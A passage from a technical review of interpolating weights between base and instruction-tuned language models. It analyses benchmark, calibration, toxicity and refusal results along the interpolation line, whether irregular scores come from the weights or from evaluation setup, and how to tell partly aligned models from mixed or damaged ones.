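| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% (λ = 0.9) | 37.7% | 40% | 24% |

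In six of the seven pairs, at least one interpolated model did better on MMLU-Pro than both endpoints, and in the Llama pair the best one equalled the tuned model. The table reports the best of nine models, and the highest of nine noisy scores tends to be too high. This could explain the 0.6-point gain in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but is much less likely to explain the gains of about two points in the larger Gemma models, whose scores rise smoothly to a peak and then fall.

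Hu and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models. On MMLU-Pro, the best Gemma merge beat the tuned model by less than one point at 4 billion weights and by about four points at 12 and 27 billion. However, tuning had lowered the accuracy of the two larger models, so part of their gain was recovered accuracy. Compared with the better of the base and tuned models, the gain from linear interpolation grew with size in the Gemma family (0.9, 1.8 and 2.2 points) but not in the Qwen family (0.6, 4.9 and 2.2 points).

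They also found smoother accuracy curves in larger Gemma models, so the exact choice of λ mattered less. This could mean the loss landscape is flatter, but they normalised the curves before comparing them, which makes random error look larger in models whose accuracy hardly changes along the line. The smallest Gemma model is an especially poor test because its base and tuned versions scored 11.2% and 14.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%.

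### Low points on the line

A few interpolated models scored below both endpoints. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on IFEval, where the base model scored 29.4% and the tuned model 71.4%, but linear interpolation gave 23.1% at λ = 0.2 and 27.0% at λ = 0.4. With about 500 prompts, the random error in one score is roughly two points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop at λ = 0.2.

A barrier is also an unlikely explanation. The IFEval scores for linear interpolation alternate between high and low, at 31.1%, 23.1%, 43.3%, 27.0% and 50.1% from λ = 0.1 to 0.5. SLERP should produce almost the same weights, yet its scores rise steadily over this range and reach 44.9% at λ = 0.4. At that λ, the two methods score within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro and BBH and within 1.5 points on MATH. A general breakdown would have affected those scores too. Either IFEval is very sensitive to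 tiny differences between these models, or something differed in how the researchers built or tested them.

The Qwen models' mathematics scores also fall well below the chord. At λ = 0.9, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.6% of the MATH problems, about 12 points below the chord, compared with 22.6% for the base model. The shortfall comes mainly from a jump in the score between λ = 0.9 and the tuned model, where Hu and colleagues' toxicity scores also jump. If we defined an accuracy barrier in the same way as a loss barrier, the shortfall would count as one, even though no model on the line does worse at mathematics than the base model.

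Hu and colleagues do not report the loss, so their results alone cannot rule out a loss barrier. Peng and colleagues interpolated linearly between Llama 2 and its chat version in 20 steps, but they measured only refusals, so their results cannot rule one out either.

The most direct evidence comes from Wang's measurements of loss on Wikipedia text, which fell steadily from the tuned model to the base model in all four pairs. When loss changes in only one direction, it can rise above the straight line between the endpoint losses by no more than the difference between them. That difference was at most 0.09 nats, compared with barriers of several nats between separately pretrained models. *Thinking at the Right Size* also found a smooth change in loss between base and post-trained student models. Together with the accuracy results, these measurements make a large barrier very unlikely for ordinary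 instruction tuning, at least on the kinds of text that researchers have tested.

### Capability changes along with alignment

Changing λ affects Gemma-3-12B's capability as well as how aligned it is. The model solved 16.3% of the hardest MATH problems at λ = 0, 43.3% at the midpoint and 55.8% after tuning. This change is hard to see from MMLU-Pro alone, where the model's scores stay between 39.8% and 44.2%.

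Some of this increase may come from better use of abilities that the base model already had. The experiments with borrowed openings in the previous section showed how much a base model's mathematics can depend on how its response begins. Either way, if a researcher compares, for example, how often models at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 deceive a user, the models will also differ in how well they reason, and that could affect the result.

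The share of the tuning gain reached at a given λ also varies by ability and by model, so we cannot read λ as the fraction of tuning that a model has received. At the midpoint, Gemma-3-12B had made 68% of its total gain in mathematics but only 47% of its gain in following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B had made 24% and 49% of these gains, respectively.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same after training even if the questions it answers correctly change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question before and after training. It counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and incorrectly after, and as gained in the reverse case. A model that forgets 10% of the questions and gains another 10% has the same accuracy as before.

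Lucky guesses produce some of these switches, so the researchers subtracted the number that guessing would cause. If a model has accuracy a on questions with k options, and guesses evenly whenever it does not know the answer, the share it gets right by luck is

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

They multiplied this share before training by the error rate after training to estimate how much apparent forgetting was due to chance. Even after this correction, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of facts and cultural knowledge, while improving mathematics. Nobody has published such a count for the models between a base model and its assistant, so we do not know whether the most accurate models on Hu and colleagues' curves keep the base model's knowledge or have lost some of it while gaining in other areas.

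### Confidence and variety

The most consistent change that Hu and colleagues found was in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them should be right. To calculate the expected calibration error, we sort N answers into bins by confidence and average the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

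where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. For example, suppose a model gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, then gives 50 with 90% confidence and gets 25 right. The mismatch is 0 in the first bin and 0.4 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.2.

Tuning increased this error on MMLU-Pro in all eight pairs, from 0.024 to 0.533 in Gemma-3-12B. If the tuned Gemma model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, while its accuracy was only 40%. By the same calculation, the midpoint model's average confidence was about 71% and its accuracy was 44%. On GPQA, Hu and colleagues measured average confidence directly and found that tuning raised it from around 40% to over 90%.

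For Gemma-3-12B, calibration error rose by 0.04 to 0.05 at each step up to λ = 0.9, staying close to the straight line between its endpoint values, while accuracy rose above its own line. At λ = 0.4, the model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned model and had less than half its calibration error. On these two measures, Hu and colleagues are right to present such models as better than the tuned parent. But it satisfied the instructions in only 41% of IFEval prompts, compared with 77% for the tuned model, so few people would prefer it as an assistant. At λ = 0.9, the model was almost as good as the tuned model at instruction following and mathematics, and its calibration error was about a fifth lower.

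Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct overconfidence. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, so it cannot change the top-ranked answer or the accuracy. Unlike merging, it requires a set of labelled questions for each task to find the right number.

Hu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B on NoveltyBench, which gives a model open-ended prompts and measures how many distinct ideas it produces and how useful they are. The tuned model repeated itself more than the base model, but some models interpolated between the two gave useful answers with more variety than the tuned model. On SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people answered surveys and experiments, the best interpolated model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

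Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After Alignment*, looked for output diversity in merged models off the straight line. They took the layers nearest the input from an aligned model and the rest from its base model, and tried every dividing point in a 32-layer Llama 2 model and a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model. This amounts to giving each layer its own λ of either 0 or 1, whereas all layers have the same λ on the straight line.

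Each model wrote ten responses to each of 500 inputs in four tasks, including translation and story writing. The researchers measured variety of meaning by comparing embeddings of the responses. Almost every hybrid produced more varied responses than the aligned model. In Llama 2, the quality of translations and summaries generally rose as more layers came from the aligned model. In Qwen2.5, every hybrid produced higher-quality responses than the aligned model, but the prompts used a plain format that suited the base model, which also outperformed the aligned model.

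In one respect, these hybrids test compatibility more severely than averaging does, because a layer from the base model must work directly with the output of a tuned layer. Their success suggests that the usable region extends some way to either side of the line between the two models. Lin and colleagues' models with different averaging ratios for different layers are further evidence of this.

### Beyond the tuned model

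Hu and colleagues also continued past the tuned Gemma-3-12B by adding more than the full weight difference to the base model.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | BBH | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 63.3% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1 | 38.4% | 62.8% | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 61.7% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| 1.4 | 32.5% | 59.0% | 64.5% | 42.2% |
| 1.6 | 26.0% | 53.7% | 50.5% | 21.4% |
| 1.8 | 17.8% | 43.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
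| 2 | 11.6% | 31.7% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

At λ = 2, the model scored near chance on MMLU-Pro and below the base model on IFEval and MATH. The usable region therefore ends between one and two weight differences from the base, at least in this direction and for this model.

No test score fell by as much as two points at the first step past the tuned model, but the decline then accelerated. The mathematics score had halved by about λ = 1.55, and the instruction-following score by about 1.75. Long solutions may be more fragile because a single error can make the answer wrong.

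This collapse also shows that the benchmarks can detect when a model breaks down, which makes the lack of a similar collapse between λ = 0 and λ = 1 more informative. The tuned model is not at the centre of the usable region, because moving one weight difference from it towards the base gives a working model, while moving the same distance in the opposite direction gives a useless one.

### Does tuning end in a sharp minimum?

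To explain their results, Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning drives a model into a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply on all sides and the model is overconfident. The base model lies in a broader, flatter basin. In their account, interpolation moves the weights out of the sharp minimum towards the flatter region, which improves calibration and accuracy.

They offer this as an interpretation and did not measure the curvature. They also assume that tuned models stay linearly connected to their starting point, which a barrier test is supposed to establish. They cite Frankle and colleagues for this claim, but Frankle and colleagues tested the line between two finished models.

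Their own results show little sign of a sharp minimum along this line. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell steadily through the tuned model, by about 1.5 points at each step from λ = 0.9 to 1.1. Mathematics scores hardly changed over the same range, and instruction following had only a shallow peak. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to loss, but a very narrow minimum should have shown up in these scores. Chen and colleagues also found that chat models tolerate a good deal of random change to their weights, although they did not test base models for comparison.

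Tuning can raise a model's confidence without leading to a sharp minimum. Suppose tuning multiplies the model's score for every possible answer by ten. The model's first choice stays the same, but with two options, a confidence of 60% in the base model becomes 98% in the tuned one. If the scores change linearly along the path, the confidence at the midpoint is 90%. Interpolating back towards the base then reduces overconfidence in much the same way as temperature scaling.

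This doesn't explain why accuracy rises above both endpoints, because multiplying the scores leaves the model's choices unchanged. Averaging might explain it. If the base and tuned models make partly different mistakes, combining their scores can cancel some of those mistakes, and interpolating weights can have nearly the same effect. Hu and colleagues mention a related idea, that merging approximates an average over many plausible models, but acknowledge that they have no formal theory of the gains.

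Measuring the loss at three nearby points would test the geometric explanation directly. The curvature along the line is approximately

[L(λ + h) − 2L(λ) + L(λ − h)] / h²

Estimating the curvature with h = 0.1 requires the loss at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 for the tuned model and at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the base model. All six losses must be measured on the same text, which would have to include conversations as well as ordinary web pages. If the tuned model lies in a sharper minimum than the base model, its curvature should be clearly larger.

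### Pairs with lighter and heavier training

The lightest tuning produced the flattest path. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports interpolating between a model with 135 million weights before and after supervised instruction tuning. The model's average score on six tasks was 41.41% before tuning and 41.37% after, and the four interpolated models scored between 41.33% and 41.50%. The developers released the model at λ = 0.875, which scored highest, but noted that the differences were too small to establish a benefit. They did not use conversational quality to choose between the candidates. Because tuning barely changed the average, this test could hardly have revealed a trade-off, though it would have revealed a collapse in performance between the endpoints.

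Harmon and colleagues report the result closest to a loss barrier. They interpolated between each of three models and the checkpoint it was trained from. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came from further pretraining a general base model on a large amount of code. OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B came from training instruction-tuned models on large sets of worked reasoning.

OpenThinker-7B improved slightly when the researchers mixed in some of its starting weights. The other two models got worse even with a small share of their starting weights, and OpenThinker3-7B got much worse. Harmon and colleagues suspect that these models had moved further from their starting points than the models people usually merge. That would fit the bound derived earlier, in which the largest possible barrier grows with the square of the distance, but they did not test this explanation.

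A loss barrier is one possible cause of the failures, but the experiments measured accuracy rather than loss, and mainly compared the merged models with the fully trained ones. A merged model can be worse than the trained one simply because the starting model is worse. But that decline would be steady along the line from the starting model to the trained one, and would not normally be severe after a small step.

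The scoring method may also have contributed. Models had to give their choice in a fixed format, and Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a program or gave a number instead of a letter. They warn that scores for such models depend heavily on how the answer is extracted. An interpolated reasoning model might similarly reach the right answer but present it in the wrong format, as one of Wu and colleagues' models did when it used the wrong marker. Measuring the loss on fixed texts along the OpenThinker3 line would avoid this problem, because the model would not have to write an answer.

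## Whether a spike belongs to the weights or to the measurement

Several scores in Hu and colleagues' tables dip, jump or zigzag as λ changes. A dip can be a feature of the loss landscape, meaning that the weights at that point make a worse model. It can also come from the test, for example if some models received a different prompt format.

A real barrier usually harms many abilities at once. Rofin and colleagues found one when they interpolated between DistilGPT-2 and a model with the same architecture that they trained from scratch. In the middle of the path between the two models, perplexity rose, the generated text became more repetitive and its grammar score fell. If one score drops at a certain λ while the others stay level, the test is a more likely cause than the weights.

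### What each measure can detect

Each of the main ways to test an interpolated model can miss some changes and exaggerate others.

| Measure | What the model does | Changes it can miss | Faults that can look like a dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | Assigns probabilities to a fixed text | Lost refusals or instruction following | Dividing the text into different tokens |
| Loss on chat data | Assigns probabilities to fixed answers | Errors that appear only in the model's own writing | A wrong or missing chat template |
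| Multiple-choice accuracy | Ranks a few given answers | Changes in confidence; failure to write or stop properly | A habit of choosing one option |
| Scores for generated text | Writes a whole response | Small shifts in probability | A wrong end marker, length limit or grader |

A chat template is the set of markers that separate a user's request from the model's answer. A model produces the end marker, or end-of-turn token, when its answer is complete.

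Loss is the most sensitive of these measures and the only one that can establish a loss barrier. It needs no grader and is computed on the same text for every model. Scoring generated text is closest to how people use a model, but the score also depends on the template, the decoding method, the stopping rule, and the grader.

The loss on chat data depends on which tokens it includes. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that, in a set of training conversations, base models gave the requests on their own a lower average log-probability than the answers that followed them. Averaging the loss over both could therefore hide a change that affects only the answers.

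Preference data pairs each request with one answer that people preferred and one they rejected. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows which answer is more likely under the model. This difference can change sign partway along the line while the loss on each answer changes steadily, so the preference can switch without a barrier.

### Perplexity between base and tuned models

A tuned model often predicts web text slightly worse than its base model, so the loss on that text has to rise somewhere between them. If it rises at a steady rate, it follows the straight line between the two models' losses, and there is no barrier.

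The comparison with the chord has to use loss, because perplexity is the exponential of loss and a straight chord in loss becomes a curve in perplexity. In the invented example from the first section, the endpoint perplexities were 7.4 and 13.5, which average 10.4, but the chord's midpoint corresponds to a perplexity of 10.0. A midpoint model with a perplexity of 10.3 would be below the average perplexity but about 0.03 nats above the chord, so a small barrier could go unnoticed on a perplexity plot.

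Few measurements of loss on the line from a base model to its tuned version have been published, apart from Wang's and those in *Thinking at the Right Size*. None seem to use refusals or preference data, although these would be more relevant to alignment.

### Two merging methods that should agree

The zigzag noted earlier in Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval scores appears with linear interpolation but not with SLERP, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, SLERP gives

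θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_base + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] θ_tuned

For a small angle, sin x is almost equal to x, so the two coefficients become 1 − λ and λ, as in linear interpolation. At the midpoint, both coefficients are 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)). The SLERP model is then the linear one with every weight multiplied by

1 / cos(Ω/2) ≈ 1 + Ω²/8

Wang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models, one transformer block at a time. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 in all eight, so the angle was below about 8 degrees and the two midpoints differed by at most 0.25%. In six of the models, tuning changed the weights by less than 5% of their length. With a 5% change, the midpoints differ by about 0.03%, which is less than a hundredth of the distance between the base and tuned models.

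The two methods should therefore produce almost the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU-Pro scores agree with this but the IFEval scores do not.

| λ | IFEval, SLERP | IFEval, linear | MMLU-Pro, SLERP | MMLU-Pro, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 23.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| 0.3 | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| 0.4 | 44.9% | 27.0% | 45.1% | 45.2% |
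| 0.5 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 0.6 | 53.4% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 0.7 | 55.8% | 34.0% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 56.9% | 45.0% | 45.2% |

The linear scores fall on two smooth curves. At λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they are within three points of the SLERP scores. At the other five positions, they are between 60% and 65% of the SLERP scores and rise steadily from 23.1% to 36.4%. A rough loss surface would probably scatter the scores rather than sort them into two rising curves. Running the test in two different ways could easily produce this pattern.

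The smallest Qwen model provides better evidence. At the midpoint, its SLERP and linear versions have the same accuracy and calibration error on all three multiple-choice tests, to the last published digit. The two versions very probably have the same weights, or nearly so. SLERP programs commonly switch to linear interpolation when the weights are almost parallel, and FusionBench's *merge llm* page gives 0.9995 as the default threshold for one such program. If Hu and colleagues' tool did this, the two midpoints could match exactly.

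Yet these two versions scored 24.8% and 20.0% on IFEval, a difference of 26 prompts out of 541. On the hardest MATH problems, they differed by only two problems out of 1,324. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two midpoint versions had the same score on every test, including IFEval. The simplest explanation is that IFEval was run under different conditions for one of the 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

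Llama's IFEval scores contain another irregularity. The strict score is a share of 541 prompts, so it must correspond to a whole number of prompts. This holds for the base model, the tuned model and all nine SLERP merges, but not for eight of the nine DARE-TIES merges, which suggests that Hu and colleagues calculated those eight scores differently, perhaps by counting individual instructions or averaging several figures. At λ = 0.1, the DARE-TIES merge scored 28.8% and the SLERP merge 14.4%, although their MMLU-Pro scores differed by less than 0.1 points.

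### What could have gone wrong on IFEval

In their appendix, Hu and colleagues specify the number format, the prompts of a public leaderboard, and strict scoring for IFEval, but not a chat template, an end-of-turn token or a length limit. They built the models with Arcee AI's *mergekit*, which has separate settings for the number format, the chat template and the tokenizer. Two models with almost the same weights could therefore have had different templates or end-of-turn tokens.

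MATH also requires the model to write, but the low points don't appear there, which narrows the possible causes. At λ = 0.6 and 0.7, the linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B solved 30.5% and 32.0% of the problems, and the SLERP merges solved 30.0% and 32.3%. Each MATH prompt contains four solved examples that show the model the expected format, and the grader checks only the final answer. IFEval gives no examples and checks the whole response.

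A model that answers correctly and then keeps writing could therefore pass MATH but fail IFEval, where prompts may set a maximum length or require a particular ending. Base models are prone to running on like this. In *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), 28 of 32 texts generated by the base version of Qwen2.5-7B showed signs of continuing the prompt. A missing end marker or template in some merges would explain the zigzag, but this is an inference from the scores.

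The low scores are 12 to 22 points below those for SLERP, and random error of about two points per score is too small to explain that gap.

Rounding is also an unlikely cause. Hu and colleagues ran the models in BF16, a number format with about eight binary digits of precision. A weight near 0.02 then has a typical rounding error of about 0.000035. In Chen and colleagues' noise experiments, the Qwen2.5-7B chat model kept its knowledge, mathematics and refusal scores even when the random noise added to its weights was almost 30 times as large. Rounding can change the wording of a response when two tokens are almost equally likely. But to explain the results, it would have to make responses worse at five positions without affecting the other four.

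### The jump at the tuned model

Other scores change abruptly in the last tenth of the line, most clearly on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups of people, some hateful and some harmless. The table also includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, while lower scores are safer on WMDP.

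| λ | ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B | ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B | WMDP, Gemma-3-12B | WMDP, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| 0.3 | 43.2% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 58.5% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| 0.6 | 45.9% | 58.2% | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.7 | 54.6% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.9 | 58.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 82.8% | 56.4% | 58.4% |

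If the scores are taken at face value, all of Qwen's safety gain and about two-thirds of Gemma's occur between λ = 0.9 and the tuned model. But what the scores mean depends on how the test works. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, uses ToxiGen to test whether a model can label statements as toxic or neutral. Separately, it has the model continue a statement, and another model rates the continuation's toxicity. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) uses a multiple-choice version, scored by accuracy.

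Hu and colleagues describe their test as one of generative toxicity, but the scores look more like those from a labelling task. Gemma's score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2% up to the midpoint, even though its mathematics and instruction-following scores more than double. Such a steady score would be surprising for freely written text, but natural if the model gave nearly every statement the same label and that label was right 43.2% of the time. Always giving the other label would then score 56.8%, close to Gemma's 58% at λ = 0.8 and 0.9 and to the scores of all the Qwen merges.

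On this reading, Gemma switches from one fixed label to the other and distinguishes hateful statements from harmless ones only at λ = 1. More than a quarter of the statements would have changed label twice. This cannot happen if each label's score changes linearly with λ, because the difference between the two scores would then cross zero only once. Other combinations of right and wrong answers could also produce 58%, so we would need the individual labels to confirm this reading.

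Even a single switch is hard to place so late on the line. Suppose the log-odds of the correct label are −a in the base model and b in the tuned one. If they change linearly, the model switches at

λ = a / (a + b)

Suppose the log-odds of the correct label change linearly from −a at the base model to b at the tuned model. The label then flips at a/(a + b) of the way along the path, which is above 0.9 only if a is more than nine times b. If the tuned model labels a statement correctly with 90% confidence, b is about 2.2, so a must be above 19.8. The base model would have to assign the wrong label about 400 million times the probability of the correct one. A large jump in the last tenth of the path therefore requires either a strongly nonlinear response to the weights or a change in the test.

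The test could easily differ at λ = 1, because that model is the developer's released version, whereas the merging tool produced the others. If the evaluation applied the chat template only to the released model, its scores could jump even if its weights were hardly better than those at λ = 0.9.

Several other results fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on MMLU-Pro rises by 0.04 from λ = 0.8 to 0.9 and by 0.19 in the next step. In that step, its IFEval score rises from 56.9% to 71.4% and its MATH score from 34.6% to 49.0%. Llama's IFEval score rises from 39.2% to 73.0% in the same step, after rising less than seven points in the previous one.

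A missing template explains Gemma-3-12B's scores less well. Its ToxiGen score rises by 28 points, but its IFEval score rises by only two and its MATH score stays the same. If the merges lacked a template, this must have harmed Qwen and Llama far more than Gemma on IFEval and MATH, which is possible because developers tune models with different mixtures of data.

The merging tool also produced the Gemma models beyond λ = 1, so if merging itself had lowered the calibration error, the error should drop again at λ = 1.1. On MMLU-Pro it instead keeps rising, from 0.431 at λ = 0.9 to 0.533 at the tuned model (λ = 1), 0.548 at λ = 1.1 and 0.565 at λ = 1.2, so merging alone does not explain the jump between 0.9 and 1. The published scores fit two remaining explanations. Either Gemma's confidence really does rise abruptly over that interval, or the extrapolated models shared a setting with the released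 model that the interpolated ones lacked.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging brings no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. They call the base model a safety floor and every merge "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Their own scores do not quite support this, since all nine Qwen merges score 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges score 1.0 to 2.6 points above it on WMDP.

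The two-point ToxiGen difference is weak evidence of harm. If the test used the 940 statements in ToxiGen's annotated test set, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points. The nine merges come from the same two models and answered the same questions, so they are not nine independent results. And if the Qwen merges give most statements the same label, the difference indicates little about how toxic the text they generate would be.

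The rise on WMDP is more likely to be real. Gemma's MMLU-Pro accuracy also rises above both endpoints in the first half of the line, so the merges may be better at multiple-choice questions in general, including those on dangerous subjects. The increase is small, and Hu and colleagues are right that it does not amount to a release of hidden dangerous knowledge.

The argument for a floor fails for the more general reason that a property of linearly interpolated models need not stay between its endpoint values, as the accuracy gains show. At the midpoint, Gemma has almost the same ToxiGen score as the base model but is far better at mathematics, and a more capable model with the same safeguards could do more harm.

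### Checks that would decide

A few inexpensive experiments would separate the two explanations.

| Check | If the weights cause the irregularity | If the test causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Build λ = 1 with the merging tool and test it like the other merges | It scores like the released model | It scores like the model at λ = 0.9 |
| Test more positions between 0.9 and 1 | The scores change somewhere between them | The jump occurs only at the released model |
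| Give every model the same template, end marker and length limit | The irregularity remains | It shrinks or disappears |
| Repeat the test with new random seeds and batch sizes | The low points stay where they are | They may move or disappear |
| Measure the loss on fixed answers | It may bend or jump at the same λ | It changes smoothly |

The first check is to compare the scores of the rebuilt tuned model at λ = 1 and the released model. The formula returns the released weights exactly at that point, so any difference must come from the accompanying files or from how the test was run. To check the zigzag, one can run Qwen2.5-7B's linear merge at λ = 0.4 with the SLERP merge's template and tokenizer files. If its IFEval score rises from 27% to about 45%, the original files caused the low score, not the weights.

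Repeating a test with new seeds helps only if the model samples its tokens at random. With greedy decoding, the seed has no effect, although a different batch size can change the rounding and therefore the response. A configuration error would also recur in every repetition, so stable low points do not prove that the weights caused them.

Finer steps require more numerical precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that is 0.02002 in the base model and 0.02026 in the tuned one can take only one value in between, so a step of 0.01 in λ leaves most such weights unchanged. Researchers would need to build and run the interpolated models in 32-bit precision.

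The loss measurements would take little extra work, because the *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, the program Hu and colleagues used, lists the log-likelihood of a text as a standard request type. A smooth loss would rule out a large barrier on the texts tested, but it could still miss a real switch in behaviour, because a few decisive tokens contribute so little to the average.

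For ToxiGen, the most informative measurement is the log-odds between the two labels, recorded for each statement at every λ. If the jump is real, many of these values will cross zero between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If the log-odds change smoothly up to a model rebuilt at λ = 1 but jump for the released model, the test caused the jump.

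## Partly aligned, mixed or damaged: how to tell

Suppose a model from the middle of the line refuses half of all harmful requests, and the checks in the previous section have ruled out a faulty test. Three quite different models could produce this result.

A partly aligned model has weaker versions of the dispositions that tuning produced. It leans towards refusing, but less strongly than the tuned model, so it takes less pressure to make it comply. Ideal RLHF with the larger penalty β/λ would produce a model that is partly aligned in this sense.

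In each response, a mixed model behaves like either the tuned model or the base model. Which one it behaves like may depend on the prompt, or it may vary between samples from the same prompt.

A damaged model has lost abilities that both endpoints have, such as writing fluent text or answering simple questions. Its refusals may be little more than a side effect of broken text.

### Ten prompts with the same average

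The invented example below shows how all of these models can refuse 50% of the time. It gives each model's long-run refusal rate on ten harmful prompts and its accuracy on simple harmless questions that both endpoints answer correctly 95% of the time.

| Model | Refusal rate on each prompt (%) | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
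| Partly aligned | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Mixture by prompt | 100 on five, 0 on five | 0 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Mixture by sample | 50 on every prompt | 0.25 | 0 | 95% |
| Damaged | 60, 45, 55, 50, 40, 55, 50, 45, 50, 50 | 0.247 | 0.003 | 40% |

The two variances come from splitting the total variance of a yes/no outcome. If pᵢ is the refusal rate on prompt i and p̄ is the average rate, then

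p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is 0.25 for all four models. All of the variance lies between prompts in the mixture by prompt, and within prompts in the mixture by sample. The damaged model looks almost the same as the mixture by sample until we test it on the harmless questions.

The split also affects how precisely we can measure the average. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats the prompt rather than the individual response as the statistical unit, because responses to the same prompt are correlated. Suppose we draw ten prompts at random from a large set and sample 20 responses to each. Treating the 200 responses as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for the refusal rate. This is correct for the mixture by sample, but the true standard error is about 8 points for the partly aligned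 model and 16 for the mixture by prompt. Adding prompts would therefore improve precision more than sampling further responses to the same ones.

Fully tuned models also vary from sample to sample, so variation in models from the middle of the line should be compared with theirs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four instruction-tuned models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (settings for the randomness of sampling). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts. Most of the highly unstable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, where the safe answer is less clear.

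For Qwen2.5-7B, the label changed on 81 prompts even with greedy decoding, and Larsen traced at least nine of these changes to the judge alone. A prompt on which the tuned model already behaves inconsistently is of little use for assessing models in the middle of the line. The most useful prompts are those on which both endpoints behave consistently but in opposite ways.

### Looking behind the refusal rate

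A partly aligned model can easily be mistaken for a mixture by prompt, because greedy decoding turns its gradual change in log-odds into a sudden jump on each prompt. Random sampling can produce nearly the same effect when the endpoints disagree strongly.

The log-odds of refusing can distinguish a partly aligned model from a mixture by prompt. Suppose they are −4 in the base model and +10 in the tuned model for one request, and −8 and +2 for another. If they change linearly with λ, they are +3 and −3 at the midpoint, so the model refuses the first request 95% of the time and the second 5%. It behaves much like the tuned model on the first request and the base model on the second, but both log-odds lie between the endpoint values. In a true mixture by prompt, they would be close to +10 and −8.

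If a more persuasive wording lowers the log-odds of refusal by 4, the midpoint model's refusal rate on the first request falls from 95% to 27%, while the tuned model still refuses more than 99% of the time. The midpoint model's disposition to refuse is weaker in this sense, and testing only one wording per request would not reveal this.

A mixture by sample, in which each response comes from one endpoint or the other, requires a different test, because a partly aligned model could also refuse every prompt half the time. We can measure how often two habits that distinguish the tuned model from the base model occur together, such as opening with a short summary and closing with an offer of help. Suppose each habit appears in 90% of the tuned model's responses and 10% of the base model's, independently of the other. In an even mixture, the two habits have a correlation of 0.64. If each habit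 were instead weakened separately, the correlation would be near zero.

But one early choice can make the rest of the response resemble that of either endpoint model, as the borrowed openings did in mathematics. To account for this, we can give the interpolated model the tuned model's opening and measure how it continues. A mixture should continue much as the tuned model does, whereas a partly aligned model should still show the tuned model's later behaviours less often.

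Exact mixtures of whole responses are easy to rule out. If the tuned model assigns probability p to a response, an even mixture of the pretrained and tuned models assigns it at least p/2, so the total loss on that response is at most 0.69 nats above the tuned model's, however long the response. Over 300 tokens, that is at most 0.0023 nats per token. Almost any change to the weights will have a larger effect, so the mixture hypothesis is only plausible for broad types of behaviour, not for exact wording.

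A gradual change in the average response also cannot show whether a model is partly aligned or produces a mixture of the two endpoints' responses. *MI-Distillation* (2026) interpolates between instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two models with about 3 billion weights and compares embeddings of the reasoning that the interpolated models write. The embeddings shift steadily along the line, and neighbouring values of λ give similar text. But the average embedding would also shift steadily if the proportions of a mixture changed steadily with λ. The spread of embeddings at a single λ would be more informative, since a mixture should produce two clusters near the endpoints, while a partly aligned model should produce one cluster between them.

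### Recognising damage

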